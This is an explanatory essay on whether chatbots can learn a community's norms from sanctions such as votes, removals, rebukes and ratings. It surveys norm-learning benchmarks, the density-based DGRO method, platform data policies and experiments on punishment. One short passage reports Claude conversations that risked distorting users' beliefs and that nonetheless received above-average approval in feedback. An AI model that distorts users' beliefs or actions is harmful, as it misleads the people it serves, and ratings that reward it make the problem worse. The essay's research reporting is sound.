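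With simple prompts, the untrained models missed more than 80 per cent of the valued comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. On the woodworking forum, such a model might undervalue the regulars' affectionate insults and overvalue confident but wrong advice about which glue to use.

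Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on the particular community, but their results are stronger evidence for training in general than for local training. ModernBERT scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 communities together, only 0.01 less than when trained on each separately. Local data made a much bigger difference in the study of removals, where BERT scored 0.90 with it and 0.80 without it. The two studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but communities may vary more in what they forbid than in what they approve of.

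The benchmark also contains little information about disapproval. A comment in the bottom 70 per cent may just be ordinary, and the benchmark excludes removed comments. A bot trained on these labels would learn to tell popular replies from unremarkable ones, which would be of limited help in avoiding rebukes.

A post's vote count depends on who saw it as well as on its content. Suppose 1,000 people read a mediocre answer posted early, and 5 per cent upvote it, giving it 50 votes. A much better answer posted a day later has only 50 readers, so it gets 20 votes even though 40 per cent of them upvote it. Readers may also copy earlier votes, which would widen the gap. A forum's operator could partly correct for this by dividing votes by views, but public archives seldom include view counts.

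Votes reward things that have little to do with norms, even when timing and the author's reputation are held constant. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) analysed 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities. Posts that invited broad discussion had about 43 per cent higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and posts with many questions had about 30 per cent lower odds. The estimated penalty for toxicity was only about 5 per cent. Newcomers had about 6 per cent lower odds than established members. The beginner's question about his dovetail would therefore tend to score badly for several reasons, though he did nothing wrong. A bot that treated low scores as sanctions might learn to discourage the questions the forum is meant to answer.

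### Learning from the posts that survive

Many communities have no usable record of removals or votes, but they all have posts that stayed up. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose using these posts as the only evidence of what a community accepts. Their method, DGRO, assumes that accepted replies to similar posts resemble one another.

First, software converts every post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When the beginner asks about his dovetail, the software finds the most similar earlier posts, 150 of them in the main tests, and collects the replies they received. It then measures how closely a candidate reply resembles those accepted replies. If $x$ is the candidate's embedding and $x_j$ are the embeddings of the $n$ accepted replies, the score is

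$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

$\sigma$ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. Suppose there are only three accepted replies and $\sigma$ is 1. A patient explanation lies at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 from them, so its density is about 0.74. The kindling joke lies at distances of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.2, so its density is about 0.18. The software labels the explanation as preferred, $y^{+}$, and the joke as rejected, $y^{-}$, although nobody has compared them.

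The final step trains the bot on many such pairs with DPO, the method for paired replies that KTO competes with. For a post $h$, DPO reduces

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[r_\theta(h, y^{+}) - r_\theta(h, y^{-})\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the function that turns a number into a probability. As in KTO, $r_\theta$ is the logarithm of how much more probable a reply has become since training began. The loss falls as the explanation gains probability relative to the joke.

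Gerard and Volkova first tested the density score on seven Reddit communities where votes showed which of two replies members preferred. Its accuracy in identifying the preferred reply ranged from 57 per cent on a cooking forum to 72 per cent on a history forum. A reward model trained on votes reached 72 per cent on the cooking forum and 74 per cent on the history forum. The score was more accurate where voters agreed more strongly. Its accuracy fell in every community when the researchers ignored the topic of the question and compared each reply with a random sample of all replies.

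The pool of earlier replies in this test included losing replies as well as winning ones, so the score measured how typical a reply was. The result shows that typical replies tend to beat unusual ones. DGRO does not treat a rebuke as a verdict on the reply it criticises. If the kindling joke and the two rebukes all stayed up, DGRO would count them as three accepted replies to a beginner, and might teach the bot to mock newcomers and scold people.

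The researchers then trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, for eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and for Russian-language groups that discuss an armed conflict. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and sounded more like the community. DGRO won 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model. Against a model trained simply to imitate community posts, it won only 54 to 58 per cent according to the paper's table, though the text gives 58.8 per cent for the Reddit community where the table has 53.8. The judges agreed with the majority of three human experts in about 78 per cent of 200 sampled cases. But a reply can sound like a member's and still break the community's norms, particularly if members often break them.

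A post can survive because members approve of it, because they put up with it or because no moderator saw it. Suppose moderators see 60 per cent of the posts that mock beginners and remove 90 per cent of those they see. They remove 54 per cent of such posts, and the other 46 per cent enter the training data as accepted. Most of these survived only because no moderator saw them. Goyal and colleagues, in their study of upvotes, cite evidence that there are far more undesirable posts than moderators can deal with. Posts that a member reported and a moderator decided to keep would be a better record of acceptance, since a moderator must have looked at them.

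Density is also unreliable when every candidate is unlike anything the community has posted. In one example, a member was discussing whether pharmacies could legally sell their own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. Both candidate replies were poor, and DGRO ranked the one that explained the keto diet higher. Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and reflects active members more than lurkers or people who have left. They advise against using it in small, polarised or fast-changing communities and regard it as a tool for analysis, at least until a community has agreed to its use and has ways to object.

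### What a bot in a live thread can see

A bot in a live thread could collect evidence of sanctions as they happen, but only if it receives messages not addressed to it. ChatGPT receives such messages in its group chats, which OpenAI is retiring, because the model has to process what users write to one another to decide when to stay quiet.

Meta AI has much narrower access to WhatsApp groups. WhatsApp says it is "on" only when somebody in the chat messages it. The Quint, an Indian news site that checked a viral claim about the assistant, reports that it can read only messages that mention it or that somebody shares with it. If two members rebuke a third without mentioning Meta AI, it doesn't receive the rebuke unless somebody shares it. Meta AI can also summarise unread messages, which might include a rebuke, but WhatsApp's *Meta AI* page says this is done in a separate system that neither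 Meta nor WhatsApp can read. If that is right, the summaries give Meta no record of the rebuke to train on.

A bot's ability to read a message doesn't determine whether its developer may train on it. For personal accounts, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on conversations unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down may release the entire conversation for training. If this applied to group threads, one member's click could release messages from others who had opted out and had never spoken to the bot.

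Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) says that staff and automated tools review interactions with its AI, partly to improve the models. Webwise's *Explained*, an Irish guide for parents and teachers, describes a WhatsApp notice warning that the assistant may keep what people share and use it to improve its answers. People see this notice when they open a chat with Meta AI, but they may share messages written by others who haven't seen it.

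Workplace assistants come under different terms. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* distinguishes business and managed workspaces from personal accounts, and the available controls depend on the plan and the workspace's settings. An employee who rebukes a colleague in a channel with an assistant may therefore have to rely on the employer's choices. On an independent forum, the operator decides what the bot logs, subject to the law and the model supplier's terms.

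Consent is harder to obtain in the observed channel because a sanction involves several people. The kindling joke and its two rebukes have three authors, and the exchange makes little sense if any of their messages is missing. If each member independently had a 20 per cent chance of opting out, all three would remain in $0.8^3$, or about 51 per cent, of such exchanges. An operator could save a general note that members object to mocking beginners and delete the messages, but the note would still draw on the words of people who may not have known that a bot was learning from them.

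### The nearest thing to a system in use

There seems to be no published case of developers training the weights of a chatbot in public use on sanctions that its users aim at one another. Companies disclose too little about their training to rule out unpublished cases, and the policies of OpenAI and Meta don't show what the makers of forum bots and workplace assistants do. Initial training does include forum text with many rebukes, but it only teaches the model to predict the words.

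The closest example comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers to the same question from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more net votes counted as preferred. The researchers trained a preference model on these pairs, trained it further on the company's own comparisons and used it as the reward model for a 32-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot scored between 1 and 8 points higher on five internal tests than one whose reward model had not been trained on the StackExchange pairs. Wang and colleagues describe this as part of an internal training process and do not report that the chatbot was released.

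Here, votes between users did shape a chatbot's weights, but they came from an old archive unrelated to any community the chatbot would join. In an earlier comparison with smaller datasets, a preference model trained only on the mathematics site did almost as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network. It evidently learned from the votes what good answers have in common across subjects. A woodworking bot would also need to learn what its own forum does differently, and pooling votes from many communities tends to average out those differences.

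## Whether models learn as well from others' sanctions as from their own

Forums contain many records of members sanctioning each other, but these help a chatbot only if a model can learn from them. The closest comparison of learning from one's own sanctions and from others' is NormGym, a benchmark in which Li and colleagues put language models into small simulated communities with unfamiliar norms. The models learned mainly from sanctions for their own actions. But they also received more information about those sanctions than about sanctions on others, so the experiment does not show whether they learned more because the sanctions were their own or because they had more information.

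### A newcomer in a simulated community

Each community occupies a grid laid out as a place such as a café, bank or library. The model controls a newcomer with a two-part task, for example to take a seat and then leave. Between five and nine scripted agents carry out their own tasks. One hidden norm applies to everybody. Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking it, but a red cross appears for one step on any agent that does.

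The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't have learned them in training. One forbids leaving by the left door, and another allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns. Others require a zigzag queue at the counter or assign seats by shirt colour.

The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. At each step, the model sees a picture of the scene and a list of positions, chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm. One of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent sanctioned. Li and colleagues then fix the model's last belief and test the newcomer in new episodes, where the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes both parts of the task without breaking the norm.

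| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models never exceeded 4 per cent joint success. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so it usually failed because it had not worked out the norm, rather than because it could not follow it.

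The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well they usually do. Fifty participants each attempted two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result for each. If all the norms were equally hard and each attempt either succeeded or failed, people who succeeded 41 per cent of the time would have a best-of-four success rate of 88 per cent.

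### What changed the models' beliefs

A language model rated how well each belief matched the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores rose most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. The stronger models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions after that.

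From step 40 to step 96 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Tolerated behaviour is evidence about a rule, as the forum example showed, and here the evidence against the model's belief was overwhelming. Even if the community had sanctioned only a tenth of violations, the chance of all 173 going unsanctioned would have been about one in 80 million. The model gave up its belief only when its own move was sanctioned.

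This case is better evidence of a weakness than the low average for compliance is, because even an ideal learner would usually change its belief very little after observing a single action. With up to nine other agents and 200 steps, the newcomer can observe as many as 1,800 actions, and most of them fit many possible norms.

Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. The most successful training combined choosing a permitted move with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. Joint success rose from 0.0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 test episodes. But the trained model still hardly changed its beliefs in response to other agents' sanctions or compliance.

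Training on the judging exercise alone improved the model's judgement but not its behaviour. Its accuracy at predicting whether another agent's move would break the norm rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent (guessing would give 50), but its joint success stayed at zero. Part of the reason may be that this training didn't make it better at completing the task. Still, a classifier trained on forum members' rebukes does the same kind of judging, and this result suggests that learning to judge other people's posts won't by itself improve a bot's own replies.

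### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues tested a different kind of community, in which language models debate multiple-choice questions. Two established members follow a hidden norm about how to write, and the newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, has to work it out. The 48 norms include using a smiley, writing exactly three paragraphs and opening with the made-up word "gramblix". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the members sanction the newcomer by excluding it. They answer "No response.", with no hint of what was wrong, and withhold the reasoning that would have helped it with the question.

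The established members always comply, so the newcomer never sees anyone else sanctioned. It can learn only from their compliant messages and its own exclusions. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning from others' behaviour, but not about learning from others' sanctions.

A memory of past debates was not enough. With memory alone, the newcomer answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly, and even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, rarely followed the norm. These results may understate what memory can do, because the published prompts for this version encourage the newcomer to re-establish dialogue if others stop engaging but don't mention that a norm exists. A forum's operator could easily tell a bot that there is one.

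The editing components that Wynn and colleagues added did better, but their results varied. The simplest, which only makes messages resemble those of the members, complied about 61 per cent of the time. The most elaborate also estimates what each member believes the norm to be. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, compliance averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Some differences are hard to explain by the difficulty of the norm. Qwen3 8B, using the simplest component, complied 62 per cent of the time when messages had to open with "gramblix" and less than 2 per cent when they had to open with "zorbax".

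The prompts may explain some of this unevenness. One component's editing prompt allows only plain text with no special characters, but more than a dozen of the norms require a symbol or an emoji.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer copied these habits along with the norm (over-imitation). Versions of the newcomer that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm required only a lightning bolt, but the component inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer copied somewhat less with either of the two components designed to attend to sanctions. A forum bot with this weakness might stop mocking beginners but also start signing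 off with one regular's catchphrase.

Children also copy unnecessary actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite research showing that they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would do the same, the experimenters limited each message to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer or the norm. Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply, by more than half when Gemma 4 31B did the editing. Wynn and colleagues infer that the newcomer kept copying. That is the most likely explanation, but the experimenters changed the habits as well as the downside of copying them, and long habits may also have made the norm harder to spot.

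NormGym's result seems at first to be the opposite. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still had perfect joint success on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit. NormGym measured joint success, and a newcomer that paused after every move could still score perfectly if it finished in time and broke no norm, so this measure can't detect harmless copying. The models' written beliefs suggest that they picked up rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the community's norm, and many of these concerned areas that agents supposedly had to avoid.

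NormGym and the debates also differed in the evidence available and the models used. In NormGym, an agent could have the extra habit and still be sanctioned, which is a clue that the community does not enforce the habit. The debates offered no such clue from other members. The NormGym test used a stronger model, and only on norms it had already mastered. In the debates, the simplest component was also instructed to match the members' patterns of communication, so some of its copying came from following instructions.

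### Whether the channel explains the gap

NormGym offers the most direct evidence that models learn less from seeing others sanctioned than from being sanctioned themselves. But according to the prompts Li and colleagues published, the two kinds of sanction differed in more than who was sanctioned.

| | Newcomer's own violation | Another agent's violation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A red cross in the picture and a sentence in the prompt | A red cross in the picture |
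| Memory | Marked in the record of the last ten steps, with up to five older violations kept | Not marked, though the model may have mentioned it in its saved reasoning |
| Cost to the newcomer | 20 points | None |
| Relation to the newcomer's belief | Usually contradicts it | May already fit it |

The difference in memory alone could produce much of the gap. A model can reread a note about its own violation many steps later, but if it misses a small red cross in one picture, it can't go back and look for it. On a forum, rebukes of the chatbot and rebukes of users would both be text, and software could save them the same way.

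A newcomer's own violation is also more informative than another agent's, whatever its format. The newcomer tries to avoid moves that it believes the norm forbids, so if it is sanctioned, its belief was usually wrong. A sanction that another agent receives may be one the newcomer's belief already predicted, which leaves nothing to correct. If the belief already accounts for 60 per cent of the sanctions that others receive, only the remaining 40 per cent would give even a perfect learner a reason to change it.

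The penalty of 20 points cancels the reward for completing both parts of the task. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) argue that sanctions can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about. They add that experimenters often write this stake into a language model's prompt, as Li and colleagues did by listing the penalty. In the main test, the models only read about the penalty, which never changed their weights, and nobody has measured how much this text affected their behaviour.

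Li and colleagues did test agents whose weights changed in response to penalties. These were small networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, the simpler network reached all of its goals on the familiar layout. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached 10.7 per cent of them, and its joint success was 8.0 per cent. It spent more than half its steps waiting, having mostly learned to do nothing. A forum bot trained harshly on rebukes might similarly stop making jokes altogether.

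Language models can respond to what happens to others when the information is easy to use. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave groups of ten agents 25 options with unknown average payoffs. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and payoff before choosing, so a peer's result arrived in much the same form as the agent's own. In 93 per cent of comparable cases where GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, copied a peer's option, that option was better than the best one it had found alone.

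This copying still did not help the group. The GPT-OSS agents tried fewer options between them and earned 21 per cent less than agents that couldn't see their peers. The Qwen3-14B agents sometimes used up their computing budget deciding whether and whom to observe, and made no choice in 19 per cent of rounds, compared with 2 per cent when they worked alone. A simple hand-designed algorithm did benefit from observing peers, so useful information was available. Although payoffs are not sanctions, the experiment suggests that models take account of other agents' outcomes and may rely on them too much.

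How a sanction is delivered may also matter. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), small language models repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Models that gave little received poor evaluations, which made others less likely to group with them. This sanction did little to raise their next contribution, while group discussion led to a much larger adjustment. A forum may therefore be easier to learn from than a simulation with silent sanctions, because forum members often say what they object to.

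The weakness also need not be permanent. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reinforcement-learning agents began to copy successful neighbours without being told to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models than those in NormGym, so the best current models would probably score above its 55.3 per cent. But a higher score would not show that models now learn equally well from both channels, because a model could improve just by learning faster from its own violations.

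A real forum would also be harder to learn from, because its members enforce many norms at once, overlook some violations and disagree about others. The scripted agents in NormGym were subject to one fixed norm, and every violation drew an immediate sanction.

### Children who saw an adult punished

Albert Bandura's 1965 experiment on imitation shows why researchers need to separate what an observer has learned from what it does. Children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll. Some then saw the adult rewarded, some saw the adult punished, and the rest saw no consequences. According to CUNY's *Observational Learning (Modeling)*, the punishment was a scolding and a spanking. When the children could later play freely with the doll, those who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks.

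The experimenters then offered the children rewards for showing what the adult had done, and the difference between the groups disappeared. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a university page on his work, draws the usual conclusion that all three groups had learned the behaviour equally well, and that seeing the punishment had only made children less willing to perform it. Bandura did not include children who had been punished themselves, so the experiment shows that an observed sanction can restrain behaviour, but not that it works as well as a firsthand one.

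People seem to use evidence from others' sanctions readily. When Li and colleagues asked their human participants how they had worked out the norms, most said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations. These self-reports may be wrong, and the researchers didn't track how participants' beliefs changed after each kind of sanction.

A bot's behaviour could also be a poor guide to what it has learned. After reading the rebukes for the kindling joke, a bot might correctly predict that members would object to another joke like it, and still write one. Or it might avoid such jokes in ordinary threads but write one when a user asked, much as the children reproduced the attacks for juice, in which case its restraint would depend on the incentive.

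### Comparing the channels with equal evidence

A fairer experiment would keep the evidence the same and change only who received the sanction. Software would record one newcomer learning in a community, and the experimenters would give that record to fresh copies of the same model. Half the copies would read that they had made the newcomer's moves and received its sanctions, and half would read that another member had. All the copies would get each sanction in the same words and keep it in memory for the same time.

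To isolate the effect of the penalty, the experimenters would also split each group in half. One half would lose 20 points whenever a sanction appeared in the record, and the other would lose nothing. If the gap between the channels came mainly from the penalty, the copies that lost points would learn more in both groups. If it came from the channel itself, the copies that read about their own violations would learn more whether or not they lost points.

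These copies would play no part in choosing the recorded moves, so the sanctions described as their own would no longer be especially likely to contradict their beliefs. But reading "you did this" may not have the same effect as doing it. The experiment should therefore also include newcomers that choose their own moves, each paired with an observer that reads the same events as they happen.

Afterwards, the copies would take two tests modelled on Bandura's. In the first, they would act freely in new situations. In the second, they would earn points for predicting which acts the community would sanction. If the observers predicted as well as the others but broke the norm more often, they would have learned the norm without applying it. Adding habits that nobody enforces would show which channel leads to more over-imitation.

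The experiment would have to be larger than NormGym. It would need roughly 390 independent episodes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points when about half of episodes succeed. NormGym has 150 episodes on the familiar layout, and they are not fully independent because each norm is used in three of them.

The same design could compare the channels when training changes a model's weights, which none of these experiments tested. One copy of the forum's bot would train on the kindling joke and the rebukes that followed as if it had made the joke itself, and another would train on the same text as an exchange between members. Both would then answer a beginner who has just posted a crooked drawer.

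## Who sanctions, why, and whom they represent

In NormGym, every violation drew a sanction automatically, whereas on a forum somebody has to make the effort to object. The people who do may be unusual, and they may object for reasons that have little to do with the norm.

### A well-trained bot as a public good

Economists call something a public good if a group can't exclude any member from using it and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. Leibo and colleagues argue that a community's bot is a public good. Any member of the woodworking forum can ask it about glue, and doing so doesn't stop others from using it. Members maintain the bot by sanctioning it or one another, but each would prefer to leave that work to somebody else.

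Suppose the forum has 200 members. Writing a careful rebuke takes 1 unit of effort, and the resulting improvement in the bot is worth 0.02 units to each member. The total benefit is $200 \times 0.02 = 4$, or 3 after subtracting the author's effort. The author receives only 0.02 units of benefit and so ends up 0.98 worse off. If all members think only of their own gain, nobody writes the rebuke. With 2,000 members, the group's net gain would rise to 39, but the author would still lose 0.98.

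These figures leave out other reasons for sanctioning. A member who tells the bot that it gave the wrong angle may just want the right one, and a member who rebukes the joker may just want him to stop. If so, anything the bot learns is a by-product. Free riding is probably less of a problem in the observed channel, because forum members had their own reasons to sanction each other long before the bot arrived.

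Leibo and colleagues add that sanctioning on someone else's behalf can earn trust. They cite work by Jordan and colleagues (2016), which treats it as a costly signal because someone who goes to the trouble of defending a group's norms probably belongs to the group. If that trust is worth more than 0.98 to the person rebuking, they gain overall. Other members can see a public rebuke but usually can't see who pressed thumbs-down, so trust is a better incentive for rebuking than for pressing thumbs-down. The prospect of earning trust also gives people a reason to rebuke for show.

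Paying members to sanction instead might undermine cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* found in experiments that cooperation fell when an outsider could profit from punishing, and that the fall began before participants had experienced any punishment. Only a rule restricting the outsider to punishing unfair offers prevented it. A forum could hardly copy that rule, because it would have to know in advance which behaviour deserves a sanction, and that is what the bot is supposed to learn.

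Leibo and colleagues also hope that people will choose among communities. Some forums would require a lot of their members and have well-trained bots, others would require little, and people could join whichever suited them. An economic model by Tiebout (1956) predicts that this kind of choice improves public goods overall, but it assumes that moving is easy. Leibo and colleagues doubt it would be, since people with close ties to a community may find it too hard to leave.

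Leaving also changes who trains the bot. *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of Google's coding assistant, found that programmers who wrote more negative messages in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next, though the correlation was only 0.15. Still, if unhappy members of a forum tend to leave, the bot will learn mostly from people who were already content with it.

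### How many users rate, and which ones

Ratings were rare in the Google study too, though less so than hearts at Meta. Its 372 programmers were fairly regular users, each with more than ten requests in nine weeks, but they rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, and 2 per cent of their conversations contained any rating. At that rate per turn, a forum bot writing 100 replies a day would receive about four ratings a week. Software that looked for sentiment in the programmers' messages found it in about 8 per cent of turns, with roughly seven negative messages for each positive one.

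People rate far more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial whose participants had agreed to give feedback on each completed analysis. They submitted 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations. They were a small group following a study procedure, so we can't expect the same rate on a forum, but the result suggests that most silent users have opinions and lack a reason to record them.

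Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that users who click to give feedback are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and more often dissatisfied. They mention a deployed system whose user ratings put its quality at 34 per cent, while the corrected figure was 83 per cent. The corrected figure is itself a model's estimate, taken from an earlier disclosure of the same method, so it is weak evidence of the gap's true size.

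The reasoning behind the correction is sound, though. Let $q$ be the share of replies that satisfy their readers, $r_+$ the chance that a satisfied reader rates and $r_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If everybody rates honestly, then

$$\text{share of ratings that are thumbs-up} = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}.$$

Dissatisfied readers would have to be nine to ten times as likely as satisfied readers to leave a rating for 83 per cent satisfaction to produce 34 per cent approval, assuming that each group is equally likely to rate every kind of question.

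The ratings alone aren't enough to determine that ratio. Suppose 1,000 of the forum bot's replies receive 5 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Those counts could arise if a third of the replies were satisfactory and every reader had a 1.5 per cent chance of rating, or if 80 per cent were satisfactory and dissatisfied readers were eight times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their correction on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality and simulating the clicks. The plain average of the ratings missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best model missed by 4 to 13 points when given rough assumptions about how readily each kind of user clicks, while versions without those assumptions missed by 22 to 33. They suggest checking the result against a small set of interactions that people have judged separately. The method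 assumes honest ratings, so it doesn't protect against coordinated false ones.

For a bot that is learning norms, it is worse if the people who sanction it have different standards from everyone else than if they differ only in how satisfied they are. Suppose 20 of the forum's 200 members write nearly all the rebukes, and 15 of those 20 dislike jokes of any kind, but only 40 of the other 180 do. Three quarters of the active members would support a ban on jokes, compared with just over a quarter of the whole forum, and the bot would learn the ban. Giving less weight to the most active people, as OPPO did with clicks on its phone assistant, would help a little, but it can't recover the views of people who never say anything.

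Leibo and colleagues argue that if each community trains its own bot, the people who sanction it will be representative of the people who use it. Separate bots do keep out outsiders' standards by limiting who may sanction, but the participation figures suggest that only a small, self-selected part of any community does so.

A change in who leaves feedback can also look like a change in the chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received thumbs-up at an above-average rate, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase was due to the models, users' growing trust in AI or a different mix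 of people leaving feedback.

### Onlookers punish, but not consistently

Even if everybody took part, their sanctions would not simply reveal the norm. Economists have studied this with games in which people pay real money to punish each other. In one of the best-known, by Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), 66 students in Zurich played in groups of three. The first player had 100 points and could give up to half of them to the second, who had none. The third had 50 points and no stake in the division, but could spend points to punish the first player, who lost 3 points for each one spent.

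About 60 per cent of the onlookers punished any given division that fell short of an equal split. They punished worse splits harder, spending an average of 14 points when the first player gave nothing. So there was clearly a norm, and onlookers would pay to uphold it. But roughly 40 per cent didn't punish even a first player who gave nothing, and this can't be taken as approval, because punishing cost money.

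People also punished more harshly when they were the ones hurt. In a further experiment, for every 10 points by which a gift fell short of half, the recipient took away about 14 of the giver's points on average, while an onlooker took away about 6. When only an onlooker could punish, giving less still left the giver with more points. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because there was just one onlooker. A forum has many, and their mild rebukes may add up. Still, a bot that judged the seriousness of an offence by the strength of the reaction would often be measuring how personally the speaker took it.

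Reactions to the same act also depended on the circumstances. In a second game, two players could each keep 10 points or pass them to the other, which tripled their value. If one player kept the points while the partner passed theirs on, 46 per cent of onlookers punished the selfish player. If both kept their points, only 21 per cent punished either one. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that people follow a norm of cooperating if others do. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* proposes that such results could instead arise because punishing defectors costs less when there are few of them.

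If mockery spreads and members rebuke less of it, they may have come to accept it, or they may still hate it and have given up because there is too much to deal with. These explanations have different implications for the forum, but the bot would see the same decline in rebukes either way.

### Punishing people for cooperating

People sometimes punish behaviour that their group depends on. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 participant pools around the world play a game much like the problem of training a forum bot. In each round, each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group earned 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which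 members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member.

Students in all 16 participant pools punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some pools, they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens, where it was sometimes as severe as the punishment of free riders. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, and pools with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less (rank correlation −0.90). In five pools, the option to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

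Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Students who were punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. The game never revealed who had punished them, so they may have guessed that it was a high contributor. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of things like tax evasion and fare dodging. One group of undergraduates is a poor guide to an entire society, but the variation shows that the same sanction can mean different things in different groups.

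On the woodworking forum, the joker might respond to the rebuke by downvoting the next helpful post from the member who defended the beginner. Software could discount a sanction if its target had recently sanctioned the sender. That would catch direct retaliation but miss cases where a member who feels picked on takes it out on someone uninvolved.

### Enforcing norms that people privately reject

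A sanction can also be insincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) invited students to taste three non-alcoholic wines. The first two were identical, and the third contained vinegar. Before rating them, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer. All four praised the first wine, and on average they rated the second even below the one with vinegar. Of the 51 students in the final data, 27 rated the second wine below the first. Eleven rated it above, so some of the 27 may have imagined a difference, but the imbalance suggests that many were going along with the group.

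A fifth simulated taster then disagreed with the others by giving the two identical wines the same rating. The students graded everyone's skill as a taster, either anonymously or in front of the group. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter above the other simulated tasters when grading anonymously, but below them when grading publicly. Willer and colleagues call this false enforcement, and think people do it to make their own conformity look sincere.

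They found a similar pattern with 76 students and a deliberately meaningless academic text. On a scale where an A counts as 4, students gave the text an average grade of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing others praise it. Students who had praised it were again harder on a dissenter in public than in private.

The pretence also convinces observers. In a third study, 45 students read about somebody who had praised the same text, and guessed what that person privately thought of it. Their guesses averaged 7.7 out of 10 when the person had also marked down a critic, and 6.3 when the person had not. A bot that treated rebukes as evidence of sincere belief would make the same mistake.

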